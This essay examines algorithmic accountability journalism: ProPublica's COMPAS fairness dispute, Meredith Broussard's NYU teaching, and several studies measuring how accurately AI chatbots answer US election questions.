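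ProPublica's reporters, led by Julia Angwin, obtained COMPAS scores from Broward County, Florida, through a public records request. They matched the scores to criminal records to see who had reoffended within two years. Among defendants who had not reoffended, COMPAS had rated 44.9 percent of Black defendants and 23.5 percent of white defendants as medium or high risk. Among those who had, it had rated 28.0 percent of Black defendants and 47.7 percent of white defendants as low risk.

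Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that its scores were fair because they were equally accurate for Black and white defendants. ProPublica's data gave this claim some support. Among defendants COMPAS rated medium or high risk, 63 percent of Black defendants and 59 percent of white defendants reoffended.

Both sides could be right about their numbers because the two groups reoffended at different rates. For example, a test could work equally well on two groups of 100 people by two measures. In each group, it flags 60 percent of the people who will reoffend, and 60 percent of the people it flags do reoffend.

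| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 100 |
| Reoffend | 50 | 20 |
| Reoffend and were flagged | 30 | 12 |
| All people flagged | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged but don't reoffend | 20 | 8 |
| All who don't reoffend | 50 | 80 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged | 40% | 10% |

Flagged people are equally likely to reoffend in both groups, but a person who would not reoffend is four times as likely to be flagged in Group A as in Group B. This gap arises because the groups reoffend at different rates. If p is the proportion of a group that reoffends, then with these two 60 percent rates the share of non-reoffenders wrongly flagged is 0.4 × p / (1 − p). That is 40 percent in Group A, where p is 0.5, and 10 percent in Group B, where p is 0.2. In ProPublica's data, p was about 51 percent for Black defendants and 39 percent for white defendants.

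To close the gap by flagging only 10 percent of Group A's non-reoffenders, the test could wrongly flag just 5 people. If it still correctly flagged the same 30 reoffenders, about 86 percent of those flagged in Group A would reoffend, compared with 60 percent in Group B. A judge would then have to interpret the same flag differently depending on the defendant's group, which Northpointe's idea of fairness rules out.

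Broussard writes that there are about 21 mathematical definitions of fairness, that they are mutually exclusive, and that auditors must choose one for each kind of algorithm. Calling them mutually exclusive is a little too strong, since some are compatible and the conflict in the table would disappear if both groups reoffended at the same rate. But she is right that someone has to choose, and there is no mathematical way to decide. Diakopoulos faults Northpointe's definition for ignoring how many of the mistakes fell on Black people. A defendant held in jail because of a wrong flag has good reason to agree, but a judge who wants to know what a score means would look at Northpointe's figure first.

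A reporter covering a dispute like this should print both figures and say who is harmed by each kind of error. It also helps to explain how reoffending was measured. ProPublica counted new arrests, and police don't patrol every neighbourhood equally, so some of the difference between the groups could reflect policing, a weakness both sides' figures share.

ProPublica also found that Broward County was using the men's version of the tool for both men and women, even though Northpointe had made a separate version for women. This finding didn't depend on anyone's definition of fairness.

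### What outsiders can and can't prove

ProPublica could do the story because it got the scores through Florida's public records law. Many other systems are less open. American freedom of information law lets federal agencies withhold trade secrets, which can include the software they buy. New York City set up a task force to examine its algorithms, but one member, Albert Fox Cahn, said the city never gave the group the data. In Los Angeles, campaigners won an official audit of PredPol, a program that predicts where crime will happen, but the inspector general said the program was too complicated to audit. Broussard suspects the office didn't know how an algorithmic audit works.

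Reporters can sometimes get round this by collecting results from the public. More than 4,000 volunteers gave the German group AlgorithmWatch almost 6 million Google search results, which it used to study how much Google personalises them. In Nieman Lab's *More algorithmic accountability reporting, and a lot of it will be meh*, Jonathan Stray suggests that when no method works, reporters should write about the secrecy itself and ask why no independent person can check the system. Broussard could have written that kind of story about her hospital's AI.

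Reporters can find a pattern in an algorithm's results more easily than they can establish its cause. During the 2012 presidential campaign, ProPublica collected thousands of the Obama campaign's emails and reported that, in one case, the campaign was targeting people by age. The campaign was using their donation history, which correlated with age. Diakopoulos had the same difficulty when he and a colleague found longer waits for Uber cars in Washington neighbourhoods with more people of colour, even after allowing for income and population density. Drivers choose where to go, so he couldn't attribute the difference to Uber's algorithm. He suggests concentrating on outcomes. A reporter who shows that some neighbourhoods wait longer has a solid story, and others can then investigate why.

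Stray also wants reporters to ask what would happen without the algorithm, since human decisions are sometimes worse. Broussard's account of mortgage lending shows why. She cites a University of California, Berkeley study that found Black and Latino borrowers paid $765 million a year in extra interest, and warns about what algorithmic lenders could do to the racial wealth gap. But that total included loans made face to face, and the same researchers found that algorithmic lenders discriminated about 40 percent less than lenders who met their customers. A reader who learns only that algorithms still overcharged people because of race might want to go back to face-to-face lending, which overcharged them more.

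Jonathan Albright, then research director at the Tow Center, warned against ending a story once it has revealed how a system works, as some reporters do. In *Why algorithmic accountability reporting needs to go beyond transparency*, he argued that transparency is only one step towards accountability and that too much technical detail can leave people understanding less. The kidney formula was about as transparent as an algorithm gets. Yet Craig Merritt, one of the patients Durham interviewed, learned to read his own lab results and still wondered for years why his kidneys were assessed differently from everyone else's. His doctors told him it was just the calculation. In November 2023 a hospital told him that his credited waiting time had doubled, and he had a transplant three days later.

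## Teaching reporters to test AI, and Broussard's influence

Reporters need some training before they can run tests like these, and Broussard has taught many of the basic skills at NYU to students with no technical background. Her fall 2016 graduate class, NYU's *Data Journalism*, taught students to collect, analyse and present data. One example was a script that gathers information from websites, which could help a reporter find runners who may have seen the Boston Marathon bombings. The undergraduate version in spring 2024, one of NYU's *Elective Reporting Topics*, introduced similar skills, with coding described as "painless". Students' projects helped set the direction of both courses, so one class might make infographics and another a news app.

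Her later courses focus more on AI's effects on people. In spring 2025 she taught "Influence, Automation, AI", also under NYU's *Elective Reporting Topics*, where students explored how AI influences behaviour and decisions, and whether that is ethical. In 2026 she turned to video with "Social Storytelling: TikTok, Influencers, and AI", one of NYU's *Issues and Ideas* courses. Students make short explainers for TikTok or Instagram, learn to read social media statistics and discuss how influencers earn money. They also critically examine AI in media production, though they may not use AI to make their own videos. NYU listed the course again for the fall. It doesn't advertise programming as part of either course.

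### The Proof News exercise

In spring 2024 Broussard's 22 data journalism students tested five major AI chatbots on questions about that year's US presidential election. They worked with Proof News, a start-up newsroom founded by Julia Angwin, who had led ProPublica's COMPAS investigation. Three Proof staff members helped Broussard design two class sessions of three and a half hours each. According to Broussard, the group concluded that the chatbots gave inaccurate information more than half the time, even though the companies had promised to do better.

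Twenty-six people spent a combined 320 hours reaching that one conclusion. If all of them attended both sessions, 182 of those hours were class time and 138 were other work. The total excludes time spent raising money, developing the method, and building and testing the software.

Broussard doesn't give the number of questions or say what made an answer inaccurate, so readers can't check the result from her account alone. On 26 March 2024 Proof News published a story by Claire Brown headlined *Leading AI Companies Fail to Address Problems With Inaccurate Election Information*. The date and the finding fit the class exercise, but NYU isn't in the headline, and the story may be about other work.

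The exercise is easy to confuse with a test that Proof had run that January, because about half the answers in each were judged wrong. *Seeking Reliable Election Information?* (Angwin, Nelson and Palta, 2024) describes the January test, which Proof ran with a lab at the Institute for Advanced Study, a research centre in Princeton. More than 40 election officials and AI experts took part. Proof's software sent each of 26 questions to five AI models at once, and teams of experts rated the 130 answers.

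A majority of the expert raters judged 51 percent of the answers inaccurate, and at least one rater objected to 63 percent. Some of the errors could have kept people from voting. Four of the five models gave a registration deadline for Nevada weeks before the election, though the state lets people register on election day. Google's Gemini answered that there was no voting precinct with the code 19121, the postcode of a mostly Black neighbourhood in Philadelphia.

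Meta called the analysis "meaningless" because the testers had reached its model, Llama 2, through an interface for software developers rather than the product the public used. Proof News then asked the free public versions of four chatbots six questions each, and reported the results in March in *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises*. Meta's chatbot now sent every voter to a government website, and Gemini suggested a Google search. The public versions of ChatGPT and Claude correctly explained that Texas bars voters from wearing a MAGA hat at the polls, which none of the models had done in January.

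So Meta had a point about the interface. A student who tests the developer version of a model can't assume that the public gets the same answers, just as Broussard couldn't judge a cancer detector by feeding it screenshots. But OpenAI and Anthropic had each promised to direct voters to a particular election website, and in the retest neither company's chatbot did so in any of its answers. The companies couldn't blame that on the interface. Anthropic said bugs had delayed its feature.

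### What newer tests found

The class's error rate is now out of date, since the companies have replaced those models. Several groups ran larger tests before the November 2026 midterm elections. One of them, Forum AI, asked four chatbots more than 3,100 questions about the news, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). Nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. When Forum AI also counted bias and poor choice of sources, 90 percent failed. On foreign policy, 35 percent of answers cited state-controlled media such as Russia's RT, according to The Star's *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* (2026).

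A test in June is a better model for students because its method is so explicit. De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026) ran it for the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group that studies disinformation. In *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*, they tested six models on election rules in ten states. For each state, they wrote 15 ordinary voter questions and five leading questions based on false or disputed claims. They asked every question in English and Spanish, which produced 2,400 answers. Before scoring the answers to the ordinary questions, they wrote full correct answers from official sources.

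In English, 6 percent of the answers to the ordinary questions were inaccurate, another 6 percent were out of date, and 16 percent were correct but left out something a voter might need, such as a deadline. A reporter could therefore describe 6, 12 or 29 percent of the answers as wrong, depending on whether "wrong" includes outdated and incomplete ones (the last figure reflects rounding). The best model, GPT-5.5, gave accurate and complete answers 89 percent of the time. Meta's Muse Spark did so 61 percent of the time, and twice gave the wrong date for Election Day. Across all six models, 71 percent of answers were accurate and complete in English, compared with 55 percent in Spanish.

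The error rates of 51 percent in January 2024, 36 percent in May 2026 and 12 percent in June 2026 aren't directly comparable, because the testers used different questions, products and definitions of an error. De la Fuente and colleagues also chose states with changing or disputed rules, where mistakes were more likely, and asked each question only once. The chatbots have probably improved, but these tests can't show by how much.

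Chatbots have done better with false claims than with ordinary election rules. In the January 2024 workshop, all five models satisfied every reviewer on only one question, which was about claims that the 2020 election had been stolen. In June 2026, no model endorsed the false or misleading claims in the English questions more than 4 percent of the time. An experiment on foreign propaganda was less reassuring. Chatbots debunked false stories about three-quarters of the time, according to Michigan Public's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). Still, a class that tested chatbots only on conspiracy theories would have missed most of the errors that could stop someone from voting.

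### What a class can afford

After adding up the hours, Broussard wondered, but did not say, whether every computational journalism class could manage a project like hers, especially as universities rely more on adjuncts, who are usually part-time and badly paid.

The 320 hours overstate the extra work, because her 22 students would have spent 154 of them in class anyway. But few teachers could find a partner like Proof, which brought its own method and software. In Reuters Institute's *Julia Angwin fears the public sphere is about to get worse*, Angwin said she had started the newsroom with six people. If it was still that size in the spring, half the staff worked on Broussard's class.

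A cheaper exercise could follow Proof's March retest, which used only 24 answers from free chatbots. Most of the scoring was easy because the main question was narrow, namely whether each chatbot sent voters where its company had said it would. Twenty-four answers are far too few for a reliable error rate, but they were enough to show that two companies had not yet kept a promise.

AI can also do some of the checking. For ordinary questions, De la Fuente and colleagues had a language model compare each answer with the correct one and flag possible mistakes, and then seven analysts scored the answers. For the leading questions, the researchers had the model score the answers and checked a 5 percent sample by hand. Students could copy the first method fairly safely. The second saves more time, but a small sample can easily miss uncommon kinds of mistakes.

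Broussard cites the scholar James Hamilton's estimate that one major ProPublica investigation cost about $1 million and took several years. She has paid for her own projects with grants, fellowships, newsroom contracts, her research budget and sometimes her own money. She argues that free AI tools make investigations look less expensive than they are, because the features most useful for serious work cost money, as does keeping a project online. She wants new funding for these investigations but doesn't say who should provide it.

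Broussard has also sketched a curriculum for a doctorate in computational journalism, a degree that didn't exist when she applied for her first professorship. Students would learn spreadsheets, data visualisation, collecting and cleaning data from websites, and basic programming in Python or R. They would also study the history of data journalism, the economics of investigations, how to work as a staff or freelance reporter, and how to write about numbers. They would then complete a large investigation with new findings. She hasn't decided whether NYU should offer such a degree, and plans to watch a new doctorate in AI and journalism at the University of Surrey, led by Bahareh Heravi.

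Her list prepares students better for building something like Stacked Up than for testing a chatbot. It requires no class in statistics or in evaluating AI systems, although her own exercise depended on both. Students need to know how many questions to ask and what to do when two raters disagree. Those skills matter more now that a language model can write much of the code for gathering and cleaning data.

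Professors would have more reason to do this work if universities gave them credit for it. Broussard proposes that truly novel code should count as creative work in tenure and promotion decisions. She had trouble getting her own computational work reviewed because few scholars could judge both the technology and the scholarship. Promotion committees would face the same shortage when deciding which code is novel. She suggests also considering a project's impact, such as a changed policy, but admits that this is hard to track.

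Sharing the work would make it easier to judge. Broussard has argued since 2016 for reproducible methods, and Proof followed that principle in its January test by publishing every question, answer and rating. Another class could repeat that test on current models and compare the results question by question. Her thesis gives too few details about the NYU exercise for a class to do the same with it.

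### Other ways to teach AI

Some courses teach students to build with AI instead. In Duke University's AI Journalism Lab, students asked local journalists what took up too much of their time, then tried to solve the problem with AI, according to Duke Today's *The Duke Course Where Failing Is An Option* (2026). The teachers, Bill Adair and Tyler Dukes, gave a trophy for the most successful failure. The Sanford School of Public Policy, which runs the course, reports that some tools worked and others stalled.

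In Broussard's terms, the Duke students learned reporting with AI, while her students practised reporting about it. A student who has spent months trying to make a tool work will probably understand its uses and limits better than one who has scored chatbot answers for two mornings, but may never learn to hold a company accountable for its claims.

In the September 2026 keynote, Bhargava noted that AI is already changing how people learn data journalism in newsrooms and classrooms, and asked how to keep any use of it consistent with journalism's basic principles. Broussard's class asked a more basic question, whether the product gave correct answers. The two approaches complement each other, because a reporter needs some idea of how often a chatbot is wrong to use it responsibly. The Proof exercise tested the chatbots but did not measure how much the students learned.

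### Her influence on journalism education

Most of the available evidence for Broussard's influence comes from her own accounts. She reports that when she wrote her thesis, Google Scholar showed 375 publications using the word "technochauvinism". She also says *Artificial Unintelligence* is a core text in data ethics classes internationally, but doesn't name any of the classes. Staff at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, told her that the book had helped them learn about AI. She testified before a congressional task force on AI in 2019 and 2021.

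Broussard's most useful number is the 375 results from a Google Scholar search for "technochauvinism", because anyone can repeat the search. Those results include publications that mention the word in passing or disagree with the idea. A 2022 report by Jennifer Cobbe called *Technochauvinism*, published by the French university Sciences Po, is some outside confirmation that the word has spread. Broussard's audience figures are weaker evidence. She notes that WIRED, which ran an excerpt from *More than a Glitch*, reaches 30 million readers a month, but that is the whole magazine's audience.

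These figures are weak evidence of Broussard's influence on journalism education. A count of the journalism syllabuses and training guides that use her work would be much better evidence, as would citations in research on teaching journalists. Broussard's thesis doesn't include such a count, so the size of her influence on how reporters learn is still unknown.

Other people's contributions are clearer. According to Broussard, data journalism became established in American journalism schools largely through professors whose posts the Knight Foundation had funded. Many had only a bachelor's degree, and she calls them extremely effective teachers. They made working with numbers a normal part of the curriculum, but it wasn't their job to change the rules for tenure or scholarly publishing, the focus of her proposals. Diakopoulos had already named algorithmic accountability and set out many of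 its methods, and Angwin's newsroom developed the chatbot test with the Institute for Advanced Study. Broussard helped turn that test into two classes open to beginners.
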